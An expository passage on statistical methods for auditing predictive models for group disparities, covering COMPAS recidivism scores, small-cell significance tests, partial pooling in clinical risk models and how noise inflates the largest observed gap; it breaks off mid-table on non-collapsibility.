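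## Recidivism scores: testing a disparity in a cell with few people

COMPAS is a commercial program that uses 137 questions to score a US defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, its maker, Northpointe, keeps the formula secret. In the Washington Post's (2016) summary of the dispute over race, ProPublica objected that COMPAS had rated 42% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, against 22% of the white ones, and Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

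Part of the racial gap in scores could be due to age, because younger defendants get higher scores and the Black defendants in the data are younger on average than the white ones. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025) weighted or matched defendants so that Black defendants and others had similar ages, criminal records and other characteristics, and still found scores 12% to 19% higher for Black defendants. They also estimate that being younger raises the score by about 0.93%, apparently for each year. If so, a 20-year difference in age would affect the score about as much as race does.

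Adjustments like these depend on how the analyst models age. COMPAS scores don't appear to fall linearly with age, and an analyst who assumes they do can mistake an effect of age for an effect of race. An auditor can avoid that assumption by splitting defendants into cells by race, sex and age, but some of those cells contain very few people.

### An audit by race, sex and age

Tang, Xie and Zhu published such an audit, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, in October 2026. They used the data behind the original dispute, which covers 7,214 defendants according to Downey's *Predicting Crime*. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend, which flagged 3,317 defendants.

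The measure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who reoffend. In this file, 2,035 of the 3,317 flagged people reoffended, so the overall PPV is 61.4%. A group with a lower PPV has a deficit, meaning that a larger share of the people COMPAS flags in that group do not reoffend.

PPV addresses only Northpointe's side of the dispute, because two groups with the same PPV can have different false positive rates. Suppose 60 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 30 of 100 in another, and a score correctly flags two-thirds of the reoffenders in each. If the PPV is also two-thirds in both, the score flags 60 people in the first group, 20 of them wrongly, and 30 in the second, 10 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is then 50% in the first group (20 of the 40 people who don't reoffend) but only 14% in the second (10 of 70). *Fair prediction with disparate impact*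 (2016) makes the general point that a score free of predictive bias can still have a disparate impact, depending on how and where people use it.

A tolerance-based audit starts with a preset limit on the acceptable disparity. The auditor then calculates a bound that the true disparity probably exceeds. If the bound is above the limit, the auditor certifies a violation. If the bound is between zero and the limit, there is a disparity, but the data don't show that it is too large. If the bound is zero, the data don't establish any disparity in the direction tested.

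| Flagged group | Compared with | PPV, at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | White defendants | At least 2.51 points higher |
| Men under 25, all races | White defendants | At least 6.55 points higher |
| Black men under 25 | White defendants | At least 7.95 points higher |
| White women under 25 | All defendants | At least 15.42 points lower |
| White women over 45 | All defendants | At least 12.06 points lower |

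Many other groups of women also have deficits, though these two are the largest. Among defendants under 25, a COMPAS flag is more reliable than average for Black men and much less reliable for white women. This doesn't show that the racial gap changes direction between men and women, because Tang and colleagues don't report PPVs for white men by age. With those figures, an auditor could apply the Gail–Simon test from the triage section.

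The results that Tang and colleagues call "inversion regions" are confidence sets. To construct one, a statistician tests every possible size of the disparity and keeps the values that the test does not reject. This is called inverting the test, so "inversion" here does not refer to a disparity that changes direction.

### The women who are missing

Tang and colleagues left out cells with fewer than eight flagged people. Among women, this removed six combinations of race and age:

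- Hispanic women under 25
- Hispanic women aged 25 to 45
- Hispanic women over 45
- Women under 25 in the racial category "Other"
- Native American women aged 25 to 45
- Native American women over 45

The audit therefore has no result by age for Hispanic women. Their three age cells contain at most 21 women in total, so pooling them might have produced one usable group.

Analyzing the cells separately would have revealed very little. If the true PPV were 61.4%, at most one person in a cell of seven would reoffend only about 1.6% of the time, so that result would be evidence of a deficit. Two reoffenders would not be unusual enough to show one at the usual 5% level. In a cell of three, even zero reoffenders would happen about 6% of the time, so no outcome could show a deficit at that level.

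### How solid the certified differences are

PPV is 63.0% for Black defendants as a whole (1,369 of 2,174) and 59.1% for white defendants (505 of 854), a gap of 3.8 points. The evidence for this gap is weaker than it looks, because Tang and colleagues treat the white figure as if it were known exactly. Their theory allows this only when the error in the reference figure is negligible, but the white group is less than half the size of the Black group. Allowing for the error in both figures lowers the bound from 2.5 points to about 1.3 at 90% confidence, and from about 2.1 to 0.6 at 95%. With a tolerance of one point, the audit could no longer certify a violation at the 95% level. The deficits among women don't have this problem, because they are measured against the average of all 3,317 flagged defendants.

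The regions are also "pointwise", meaning each has its own 10% error rate, with no correction for the number of groups. Tang and colleagues provide a correction that uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method described in the pymetrics section, but they didn't apply it to COMPAS.

They also developed two screening tests, which miss fewer disparities but raise more false alarms. In one simulation, they divided 1,000 people into 26 groups and set every group's disparity at the tolerated limit. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the more sensitive screening test wrongly flagged at least one group in 90% of audits, compared with 5% for the formal test.

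For the 27 white women over 45, both screening tests rejected every possible size of disparity. Tang and colleagues count this as an alert, but it is poor evidence. The tests split each group into two halves and check, among other things, whether the halves differ. They reject every size of disparity if and only if the halves differ enough, regardless of how COMPAS treats the group. The alert therefore reflects how the 27 women happened to be split. The formal bound of 12.06 points doesn't depend on the split.

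*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the two-year files keep too many reoffenders, which raises the reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. This also inflates PPVs, possibly by different amounts in different cells. In these data, "reoffending" means a new arrest, since nobody can observe crimes directly. Arrest records carry their own racial bias, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai stress, so the high PPV for young Black men could partly reflect closer policing.

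### Why the usual test fails in a small cell

The Wald test, the standard test for a difference between two rates, assumes that the estimated difference follows a normal distribution. It estimates the variance of a rate as *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of people in the group. When nobody or everybody in a small group has the outcome, this formula gives zero, as if the rate were known perfectly.

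*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example from US census data, using a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. One cell, girls under 18 in the racial category "Other", contained only two people. The Wald interval for the gap between this cell and everyone else ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is too narrow for a sample of two. Because neither girl got a positive prediction, the formula assigned zero sampling error to their rate and included only the tiny error in the rate for everyone else.

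Bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data, doesn't help. Every sample drawn from two people with the same outcome contains only that outcome, and the bootstrap interval for this cell was identical to the Wald interval.

The same fault makes the Wald test find too many violations. Ferrara and colleagues audited every subgroup in the census data over 20 random splits, and varied the minimum number of people they required in each outcome category before using the test. They found 1,159 violations with a minimum of one person, and the total settled at about 1,097 once the minimum was 20 or more.

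### Exact and Bayesian tests

An exact test adds up the probabilities of the possible outcomes instead of using a normal approximation. It can be applied to the 27 white women over 45. Tang and colleagues don't say how many of them reoffended, but only 10 is consistent with their bound of 12.06 points. That is a PPV of 37%, or 24 points below average. If the true PPV were 61.4%, the probability of 10 or fewer reoffenders would be the sum of the binomial probabilities of 0 through 10, which is 0.9%.

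That is fairly strong evidence for a single test, but six racial categories and three age bands make 18 cells of women. Tang and colleagues dropped six, and Ferrara and colleagues found nobody in two others, which leaves at most ten. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests raises the *p*-value tenfold, to about 9%. The deficit is probably real, but its certified size is somewhat optimistic. Without any correction, an exact 90% bound is about 10 points.

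A Bayesian test starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate is before we see the data, and uses the data to update it. With a flat prior, every rate from 0% to 100% starts out equally likely. If *x* of *n* people have the outcome, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x* + 1. For 10 of 27, the parameters are 11 and 18, and the middle 95% of the distribution runs from about 22% to 56%. Since 61.4% is above this range, the test indicates a deficit of about 5 to 40 points.

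The size-adaptive test of Ferrara and colleagues, published in June 2025, chooses between the Wald and Bayesian methods:

1. Count the people with favorable and unfavorable outcomes, both in the group and among everyone else. This gives four numbers.
2. If all four are at least 30, use the Wald test.
3. If any is below 30, use the Bayesian test. Draw many pairs of plausible rates for the group and for everyone else, subtract one from the other each time, and take the middle 95% of the differences.
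4. Report a violation if the resulting interval excludes zero.

The choice of test depends on the smallest count, which can be low even in a large group. For example, a group of 500 people with 12 unfavorable outcomes gets the Bayesian test.

For the two girls in the census data, the Bayesian interval ran from −19 to +49 points. This reflects the uncertainty much better, but it also shows the influence of the prior. Neither girl got a positive prediction, yet most of the interval is in their favor, because a flat prior starts from an average rate of 50% and data on two people barely change it. Ferrara and colleagues also tried priors based on the training data. For a cell of 12 older Asian and Pacific Islander men, the interval was −18 to +18 points with a flat prior and −16 to +1 with the strongest of these priors. For 1,522 Black people, the choice of prior made almost no difference.

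### How extreme must the outcomes be?

The next table shows how many people in a group must have an unfavorable outcome before an exact test at the 5% level (2.5% in each direction) finds that the group gets it more often than everyone else. The test treats the rate among everyone else as known, which is reasonable when there are many of them.

| Usual rate of unfavorable outcomes | Group of 10 | Group of 30 | Group of 100 |
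|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 (70%) | 15 (50%) | 40 (40%) |
| 50% | 9 (90%) | 21 (70%) | 61 (61%) |
| 90% | Impossible | Impossible | 96 (96%) |

In the first two rows, the observed rate has to be about 40 percentage points above the usual rate to show a disparity in a group of 10, 20 points in a group of 30, and 10 points in a group of 100. When the usual rate is 90%, the test can't detect a disparity in a group of 30 even if all 30 people have the unfavorable outcome, because that would happen by chance 4.2% of the time. Rates this high are common in hiring, where most applicants for most jobs are rejected.

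Ferrara and colleagues report similar limits for their Bayesian test. To detect a disparity in a group of 10, the test requires six unfavorable outcomes if the usual rate is 30%, eight if it is 40% and nine if it is 50%. If the usual rate is 90%, the smallest group in which the test can detect a disparity is 35 people, and all 35 must have the unfavorable outcome.

In a group of 10, the Bayesian test reports a disparity when six people have the unfavorable outcome, while the exact test requires seven, but the Bayesian test also gives more false alarms. If the group's true rate is 30%, like everyone else's, six or more people will have the unfavorable outcome 4.7% of the time, and no one will have it 2.8% of the time. The Bayesian test reports a disparity in both cases, so its false-alarm rate is about 7.6%, above the intended 5%. The exact test's rate is only 1.1%, because it can't get closer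 to 5% without exceeding 2.5% in one direction. No method can hit 5% exactly with 10 people, so an auditor has to decide whether false alarms or missed disparities are worse.

The table lists the results an auditor must observe to detect a disparity. The smallest *true* disparity that an audit can reliably detect is larger, because a group whose true rate is exactly at the threshold will fall short of it nearly half the time. If the usual rate is 30%, an audit has an 80% chance of detecting a disparity when the true rate is about 76% in a group of 10, 56% in a group of 30 or 44% in a group of 100. Auditors can calculate this minimum detectable disparity before they collect any data, and should publish it for every cell.

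### A negative result is not evidence of fairness

If a group's true rate of unfavorable outcomes, such as being rejected or held in jail, is 40%, it is a third higher than a 30% rate for everyone else. The exact test would detect this disparity about 5% of the time in a group of 10, 18% in a group of 30 and 54% in a group of 100. An 80% chance of detection requires around 170 people in the group. Even a careful auditor would therefore find "no significant disparity" in the group of 10 about 95% of the time.

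When a test finds no significant disparity, the confidence interval shows how large a disparity could still exist. If 4 of 10 people have the unfavorable outcome, the exact 95% interval for the true rate is 12% to 74%. The group's true rate could be less than half the usual rate of 30% or more than twice that rate.

To find evidence of fairness, the auditor needs a different test, starting from the assumption that the disparity is too large and trying to reject that assumption. The auditor can reject it only if the whole confidence interval fits within the tolerance. With a usual rate of 30% and a tolerance of 5 percentage points either way, this takes about 320 people, even if the group's observed rate is exactly 30%. Tang and colleagues test only for violations, so a group without a certified violation has not passed their audit. They say that a sensitive screening test with the two hypotheses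 swapped remains technically challenging.

A test can also seem reliable just because its results are consistent. Ferrara and colleagues trained a model on the COMPAS data 20 times, each time with a different random split of the defendants, and compared their test with a fixed limit of 10 points. In one small cell, the disparity exceeded the fixed limit in about half the splits, while their test never found a violation. They present this consistency as an advantage, and it does prevent arbitrary accusations, but a test that can hardly ever detect anything in a cell will also give the same answer every time.

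### Repairs that hurt crossed groups

After an audit finds a gap, a developer may adjust the model to close it. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) examined whether closing a gap by race or by sex harms groups defined by both. The study used four tasks built from US census surveys, such as predicting income and employment, and did not include age or COMPAS.

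Tomar applied four kinds of repair and collected the 31,154 comparisons in which a repair narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one percentage point. Of these, 69.9% counted as hidden regressions, meaning that the gap between crossed groups grew by at least one point or accuracy for the worst-served crossed group fell by at least half a point.

Most of this figure comes from lower accuracy for the worst-served group, which occurred in 65.6% of cases. The gap between crossed groups grew in only 13.7%, and both happened in 9.4%. Tomar also ran the same check without any repair, by comparing two runs of the unadjusted model that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, including which people are sampled. These reruns produced "regressions" in 55.0% of cases.

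The high baseline is less surprising given how small the groups are. The crossed groups had a median of 161 people in the test data. If a model classifies 80% of them correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is about 3 points, so a fall of half a point is almost no evidence of a real decline. Picking the worst of about a dozen such groups adds more noise.

| Comparison | Hidden regressions |
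|---|---|
| All repairs | 69.9% |
| Rerun with no repair | 55.0% |
| All repairs except threshold optimization | 46.9% |
| Threshold optimization | 94.2% |
| Threshold optimization, acceptable accuracy only | 61.7% |

Threshold optimization sets a separate cut-off for each group so that error rates match. It accounts for nearly all of the excess over the baseline, but a sensible auditor would reject most of its models because only 256 of the 15,147 cases stayed within one percentage point of the unadjusted model's accuracy. In those 256 cases, the rate was 61.7%, with an interval of 53.5% to 70.1% that includes the baseline.

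Threshold optimization lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both in the whole population and in the worst-served crossed group, so the damage was also not specific to crossed groups. Tomar describes this as levelling down, in which a repair makes groups more equal by making the model worse for everyone. The repair changed which group was worst off in 73.4% of the flagged cases, against 58.4% for reruns, a larger difference than chance would explain. A developer who repairs a model by race or sex should therefore check the crossed groups again afterwards and compare any change with what a plain rerun produces.

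### Correcting only what the data can show

Noise also complicates repairs. A developer can train a model to be fair by penalizing every gap between groups in the training data. In small groups, many of those gaps are due to chance in sampling, and penalizing them makes the model less accurate.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (November 2026) proposes a training method called SAFER that mainly penalizes gaps larger than sampling noise would explain. Its matching measure, the significant excess, is the distance from zero to the nearer end of a gap's confidence interval. If a group trails by 20 points with an interval of 5 to 35, its significant excess is 5. If the interval runs from −3 to 43, the excess is zero because the interval includes zero, although the observed gap is still 20 points.

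During training, SAFER calculates how strong the evidence is for each group's gap. The penalty takes full effect only when the evidence passes roughly the usual 5% threshold, and fades quickly below it. SAFER also applies a second, very small penalty to every group regardless of the evidence. It avoids the Wald statistic for the reason given above, and because a model could lower a Wald-based penalty by making its predictions noisier rather than fairer.

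The benefit is clearest on a German credit data set in which almost no gaps were statistically certain. Log loss measures error and is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to what actually happens. SAFER kept it at about 0.53, the same as a model with no fairness penalty. When the researchers removed the evidence threshold and kept the penalty strong, log loss rose to about 0.69, which is what a model scores by giving everyone a 50% chance. The penalty had made the model useless in order to fix gaps that might not exist.

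On COMPAS, the improvement was smaller. Among settings that cut the average significant excess by at least half, SAFER's best log loss was 0.625, compared with 0.634 for an ordinary penalty. This comparison gives SAFER an advantage because the significant excess excludes uncertain gaps, which SAFER also mostly ignores. If another method also reduced gaps that were real but uncertain, the measure would not include that reduction.

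The main drawback of this approach, as the paper states, is that a real disparity in a small group can stay below the threshold, and SAFER then withholds most of the correction that would reduce it. In the version of the COMPAS test with the least training data, the average crossed group had 28 people, of whom about 14 counted towards the gap in true positive rates that SAFER was trying to close. If the model approved 60% of deserving people elsewhere, the full penalty would apply only if it approved 4 or fewer of those 14. If it approved 5, or 36%, SAFER would apply little of the correction.

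The threshold can also let through gaps that aren't real. It doesn't adjust for the number of groups, so with 35 groups and no real gaps, one or two would probably pass by chance. Raising the threshold would reduce these errors but leave even more small groups without a correction. Reducing both kinds of error requires more information, either from collecting more data or from partial pooling, which bases the estimate for a small group partly on similar groups.

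## Clinical prediction models: borrowing data from similar groups

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk of an outcome such as returning to hospital within 30 days. Hospitals can use the estimates to decide who gets extra care, so an auditor needs to know whether the model works as well for, say, older Hispanic women as for everyone else. But the test data may include very few such patients. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) drew a sample of 5,000 patients from US hospital records of people with diabetes. The sample contained 2,689 women, 620 women aged 80 or over, and 6 Hispanic women aged 80 or over. Dividing the patients by two sexes, four age bands and four racial groups gives 32 subgroups. Eight of these had fewer than 10 people, and nearly half had fewer than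 25.

In the researchers' scenario, a hospital refers the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk to a follow-up program. At that rate, the standard error of the referral rate is 1.6 percentage points for the 620 older women and 16 points for the 6 Hispanic ones. The share of returning patients whom the model failed to refer is even harder to measure, because it is calculated only from patients who returned. If one patient in ten returns, a group of six will include no returning patients about half the time.

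Auditors often drop such cells or merge them into a category like "other". Many developers don't even publish splits by race or age alone. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which race or ethnicity was reported for less than 4% of AI medical devices approved in the United States, and age for less than 19%.

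### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between trusting a small cell's own data and giving every cell the same figure. The simplest version pulls each cell towards the overall average:

estimate = average + *w* × (cell's own rate − average), where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of people in the cell, *σ*² is the variance of one person's result, and *τ* is the standard deviation of the cells' true rates. The weight *w* is close to 1 when the cell is large or the true rates differ a lot between cells.

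Suppose the average referral rate is 20% and *τ* is 5 points. The variance *σ*² is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In a cell of 6 people, *w* is 0.09, so if the model refers 3 of them, the raw rate of 50% becomes an estimate of about 23%. In a cell of 620, *w* is 0.91, and a raw rate of 30% becomes 29%. The cell's own rate and the average rate have equal weight in a cell of 64.

This method is called empirical Bayes because the auditor estimates *τ* from the data, by subtracting the spread that noise would produce from the spread between cells. The version of the older James–Stein method that Herlihy and colleagues tested pulls every cell by the same fraction, regardless of the cell's size.

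### Structured regression

Both methods pull older Hispanic women towards the average of all patients. Other older women, or other Hispanic patients, might be a better guide. Structured regression uses these similarities:

1. Calculate the raw figure, such as the referral rate, for each cell.
2. Describe each cell by its features. The diabetes version has 4 features for race, 4 for age, 2 for sex and 1 for each of the 32 cells. Another 7 cover health and outcomes, such as the average number of hospital stays in the previous year.
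3. Predict each cell's figure by adding up a baseline and a coefficient for each feature. For the six women, the sum includes coefficients for being Hispanic, for being 80 or over, for being a woman and for their own cell.
4. Choose the coefficients that minimize the squared errors, with more weight on larger cells, plus a penalty of *λ* times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This penalty is known as the lasso.
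5. Choose *λ* by cross-validation: fit the model to nine-tenths of the data, see how well it predicts the other tenth, and repeat for each tenth.

A cell's own coefficient is an interaction term, which covers what race, age and sex don't explain separately. The method reproduces the raw figures when *λ* is zero and gives every cell the same figure when *λ* is very large.

The penalty affects small cells much more than large ones. With the other coefficients held fixed, a cell's own coefficient stays at zero unless its raw figure differs from the prediction by more than *λσ*²/(2*n*), where *n* is the cell's size. If this threshold is half a point in a cell of 600, it is 50 points in a cell of 6.

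The diabetes version also has no terms for race and age together, though the method allows them. If a racial gap reversed with age in both sexes, the reversal would have to appear separately in the coefficients of several cells.

Ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow here because the penalty biases the estimates. Herlihy and colleagues therefore add a second regression that penalizes only the features the lasso left out. They then repeat both steps on many simulated data sets, which they build by resampling the prediction errors.

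### How much accuracy improves

The researchers trained a prediction model on a quarter of the records and treated its results on the remaining 73,988 hospital stays as the true figures. They then drew 20 samples of 5,000 stays and measured each method's accuracy by comparing its estimates with those figures on six metrics.

Structured regression, empirical Bayes and James–Stein were all substantially more accurate than separate estimates, especially in cells of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to do best in these small cells, and empirical Bayes was marginally better in larger ones. The intervals from structured regression contained the true figure about as often as they should, and were up to 20% narrower than those from separate estimates. Because width falls with the square root of the sample size, a 20% reduction is equivalent to having about 56% more data, or roughly a cell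 of 9 instead of 6.

These results don't show how well the method handles a reversal. The researchers averaged the intervals' success rate over all cells, so it could be much lower in the few cells that break the general pattern. They also found no detectable differences between groups for three of the six metrics, and any method that pulls cells' estimates together will look accurate when the cells barely differ.

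### Testing for an interaction

An auditor can test whether race-by-age interaction terms are needed by fitting one regression with only race and age and another that adds those terms. The auditor then uses an F-test to check whether the added terms reduce the squared error by more than chance would. Both regressions omit the penalty and the 32 cell features, which would fit the data perfectly.

Herlihy and colleagues tried a race-by-age test on data from real patients with artificial outcomes, so that they knew the right answer. They didn't report such a test for the real prediction model.

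| What the artificial outcomes depended on | *p*-value for race-by-age terms | Right conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.576 | Yes |
| Race and age, without an interaction | 0.089 | Yes |
| Race and age, with an interaction | 0.002 | Yes |
| Number of diagnoses only | Below 0.001 | No |

The false alarm in the last row may have occurred because the regression used each cell's average number of diagnoses in the sample, which can be far from the true average in a small cell. The table gives only one *p*-value per scenario, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

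The test can also go wrong when the same person appears many times. Herlihy and colleagues analyzed 4,282 recordings transcribed by five commercial speech recognition systems. Treating each recording as independent gave strong evidence of an interaction between race and gender (*p* < 0.001). But the recordings came from only 105 speakers. When they averaged each speaker's results, they found no such evidence, though Black speakers and men still had higher error rates.

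### How pooling can erase a reversal

A regression without a race-by-age term assumes that the racial gap is the same at every age, so it can't represent a gap that reverses between age groups. The rates in the example below are the share of returning patients whom a model failed to refer.

| | Group A | Group B | B minus A | B minus A, regression without interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80 of 400 (20%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | +10 points | +8.3 points |
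| Old | 120 of 400 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | −10 points | +8.3 points |

The regression's gap is a weighted average of the two raw gaps. The weight for each age band is *n*ₐ*n*ᵦ/(*n*ₐ + *n*ᵦ), where *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ are the numbers of people from each group in that band. The weight is 200 for the young and 19 for the old, so the result depends almost entirely on the young. The regression estimates that the model misses 37% of older B patients, although it missed only 20% of them. Its 95% interval for the gap runs from about 2.5 to 14 points, which wrongly suggests that the gap among the old is well established.

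Adding an interaction term doesn't solve the problem if the auditor then shrinks it heavily. The next table shows the results of partial pooling on the same data, which pulls each cell's estimate towards the regression's prediction. The first column is the typical size (standard deviation) of the true departures from that prediction.

| Assumed size of departures | Estimated gap among the old |
|---|---|
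| None | +8.3 points |
| 2 points | +5.9 points |
| 5 points | −0.5 points |
| 10 points | −6.1 points |
| No pooling | −10 points |

Even the direction of the estimate depends on the assumption. Four cells contain almost no information about which assumption is right, though 32 would contain more. An auditor should therefore report the raw figures alongside the pooled ones and show how the results change with the amount of pooling.

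Pooling may be reasonable here, because the raw gap among the old has an interval of about −29 to +9 points, so the reversal may not exist. Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate on average over many cells, but it produces larger errors in the cells that are truly unusual, which matter most to an auditor looking for reversals.

### What it costs to test the interaction

Modelers can include the interaction between race and age and test it before pooling. In the example, the two gaps differ by 20 points, or about 1.9 standard errors. This falls just short of statistical significance, mainly because one subgroup has only 20 people.

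With four cells of equal size and the same rates, detecting the interaction with 80% probability requires about 145 returning patients per cell. Showing that it is also a reversal requires about 310 per cell with the Gail–Simon test, because the evidence has to be strong in both directions. If one patient in ten returns, getting 310 returning patients per cell requires 3,100 patients per cell, or 12,400 in total.

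Interactions that aren't reversals can take even more data to detect. If B trails by 10 points at both ages, detecting the overall gap takes about 145 returning patients per cell. If B trails by 10 points only among older patients, detecting the interaction takes about 580 per cell. The difference between two gaps has twice the standard error of their average, so detecting a difference takes four times as much data as detecting an average of the same size.

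### Crossed groups with large gaps and little evidence

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on artificial patients with 16 diseases. They compared groups on 15 single attributes and three combinations, and measured the largest difference between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. The table shows the averages for the three combinations and four of the single attributes.

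| Attribute | Largest gap (points) | Patients with the disease in the smallest cell | Smallest reliably detectable gap (points) | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race × insurance | 70 | 3 | 102 | Not tested |
| Income × race | 64 | Less than 1 | 298 | Not tested |
| Insurance × disability | 58 | 9 | 62 | Not tested |
| Insurance | 51 | 39 | 29 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 | 9 | 60 | 11 of 16 |
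| Age | 11 | 30 | 33 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 10 | 112 | 17 | 16 of 16 |

The three combinations had the largest raw gaps but the least evidence. For two of them, a gap would have to exceed 100 points to be detected reliably, and no gap can be that large. Roy and colleagues had planned significance tests only for single attributes, and they don't claim the gaps for combinations as findings. They also point out that the audit could have missed an age gap almost three times as large as the one observed.

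Their detectable gaps are only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that both groups are as small as the smallest cell, while the largest gap may be between larger groups. This is how race could be significant for 11 diseases with a gap less than half the calculated minimum.

Crossing attributes can never make the largest gap smaller. For example, the true positive rate for uninsured patients is a weighted average of the rates for uninsured patients of each race, so at least one race has a rate as low or lower. Likewise, the insurance group with the highest rate includes at least one race with a rate as high or higher. The gap for race × insurance therefore had to be at least 51 points, the gap for insurance alone. A larger gap in crossed groups isn't by itself evidence of "compound disadvantage", though Roy and colleagues suggest at one point that it is.

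### Why the largest gap is too large

Noise inflates the largest gap further. Suppose a model refers 20% of patients in every cell, so there is no disparity. With 25 people per cell, the standard deviation of a cell's observed rate is √(0.2 × 0.8/25), or 8 percentage points. The difference between two such cells has a standard deviation of 8 × √2 = 11.3 points. The average absolute difference is 0.80 times that, or 9 points.

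The average gap between the highest and lowest rates grows as the auditor compares more cells. For normally distributed rates, it is 2.06 standard deviations with 4 cells, 3.08 with 10 and 4.09 with 30.

| People per cell | 2 cells | 4 cells | 10 cells | 30 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9 points | 16 points | 25 points | 33 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 8 points | 12 points | 16 points |
| 400 | 2 points | 4 points | 6 points | 8 points |

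An auditor with 30 cells of 25 people should therefore expect a gap of about 33 points from a perfectly even-handed model.

Real hospital data have similar cell sizes. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) audits a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, using records from the same Boston hospital as the triage audit. Dividing patients by ethnicity, gender and insurance gave 30 cells, with a median of about 45 patients and 5 deaths. The model correctly predicted 80.5% of deaths among Black patients, but 94.4% among Black women with Medicare (17 of 18) and 40.0% among Black women with "Other" insurance (2 of 5). An exact test of this pair alone gives *p* = 0.02, which is weak evidence because the pair was picked from so many cells. Al Noman and colleagues acknowledge that the 40.0% figure is imprecise.

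They argue that larger cells differ too. Among white patients, the share of deaths the model predicted ranged from 68.3% to 78.2% across four cells with 41 to 101 deaths each. Chance alone would produce a range of about 10 points, so this isn't evidence of a difference. The false positive rates in the same cells ranged from 15.3% to 23.0%. Each rate is based on hundreds of survivors, so chance alone would produce a range of only 3 or 4 points, and at least some of the variation is probably real.

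### Correcting the largest gap

One correction is to estimate how much of the spread is real. Suppose the observed rates in 30 subgroups of 100 people each have a standard deviation of 5 points, and noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 4. Variances add, so the standard deviation of the true rates is √(25 − 16) = 3 points. The gap between the highest and lowest true rates would then average about 12 points, compared with 20 for the observed rates.

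The partially pooled estimates, by contrast, understate the true range. Each is only 9/25 as far from the average as the raw estimate, so their standard deviation is 1.8 points and their largest gap is about 7 points. Partial pooling still gives better estimates for individual cells.

An auditor can also find the extreme groups in one part of the data and measure them again in another. The second measurement isn't inflated, because chance is as likely to push it down as up. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) does this for models that predict deaths. The two sets of subgroup results generally agreed, though how closely depended on the metric and the model. But splitting the data makes small groups even smaller.

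An auditor can also use a permutation test, shuffling the group labels many times and recalculating the largest gap each time, to see how large a gap chance alone produces with those cell sizes. Roy and colleagues did this 5,000 times for each single attribute, shuffling labels separately among patients with and without the disease. The same method could test crossed groups.

In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) provide software that sets a minimum group size, runs permutation tests and applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. The correction adjusts the *p*-values but not the size of the gaps between groups. They also warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results.

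However, their software can miss a complete reversal. To limit the number of tests, it compares each group with people who differ from it on every defining attribute, so it would compare young women with older men. In the first hiring table, the program selected 40% of both young B and old A applicants, and 60% of both young A and old B applicants. Each comparison would therefore show no difference, despite a 20-point gap between A and B at each age.

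Even with large samples, an audit can exaggerate gaps if it uses the model's own output to define the groups. Bissoto and colleagues used an algorithm to sort chest X-rays into 15 groups, based partly on a model's predictions of whether the heart was enlarged. Accuracy was only 61% in the worst group, compared with at least 80% in every group based on recorded attributes such as age, race and type of image. In that group, the model predicted an enlarged heart for nearly everyone, and 61% of the images did show one. The algorithm had largely put the model's positive predictions together. Such a group can be useful for finding errors, but its low accuracy isn't comparable to a gap between demographic groups.

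### Combining cells into one score

Auditors often want a single score for the whole system. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond base metric*, call the rule for combining the results of many groups a meta-metric, and show that different rules can lead to conflicting conclusions. For example, suppose two systems have these selection rates in four cells:

| | Cell 1 (40% of people) | Cell 2 (30%) | Cell 3 (25%) | Cell 4 (5%) |
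|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| System Y | 58% | 58% | 42% | 42% |

Three reasonable rules give these scores, where lower is fairer:

| Rule | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate minus lowest | 20 points | 16 points |
| Average difference over all pairs of cells | 10 points | 10.7 points |
| Average distance from the overall rate, weighted by cell size | 1.9 points | 6.7 points |

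System X looks worse under the first rule, and System Y looks worse under the other two. The first rule is based on the worst-treated cell, however small, while the third gives almost no weight to a cell with 5% of the people. Monnier and colleagues argue that auditors should explicitly justify their choice of rule, since it depends on what they mean by fairness.

Noise also affects the rules differently. Even with no true disparity, the highest-minus-lowest score rises from 9 to 33 points as the number of cells increases from 2 to 30, with 25 people in each. The average difference over all pairs stays at 9 points, so it is safer for comparing audits with different numbers of cells, provided the cells are of similar size.

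### Non-collapsibility

A pooled figure can also differ from the subgroup figures because of how the measure works, even if groups A and B have the same mix of ages and there is no noise. For example, a model flags some patients in each group as high-risk. The odds of a flag are the number of patients flagged divided by the number not flagged, and the odds ratio is B's odds divided by A's.

| | Group A flagged | Group B flagged | B minus A | Odds ratio |
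|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 | +40 points | 9 |
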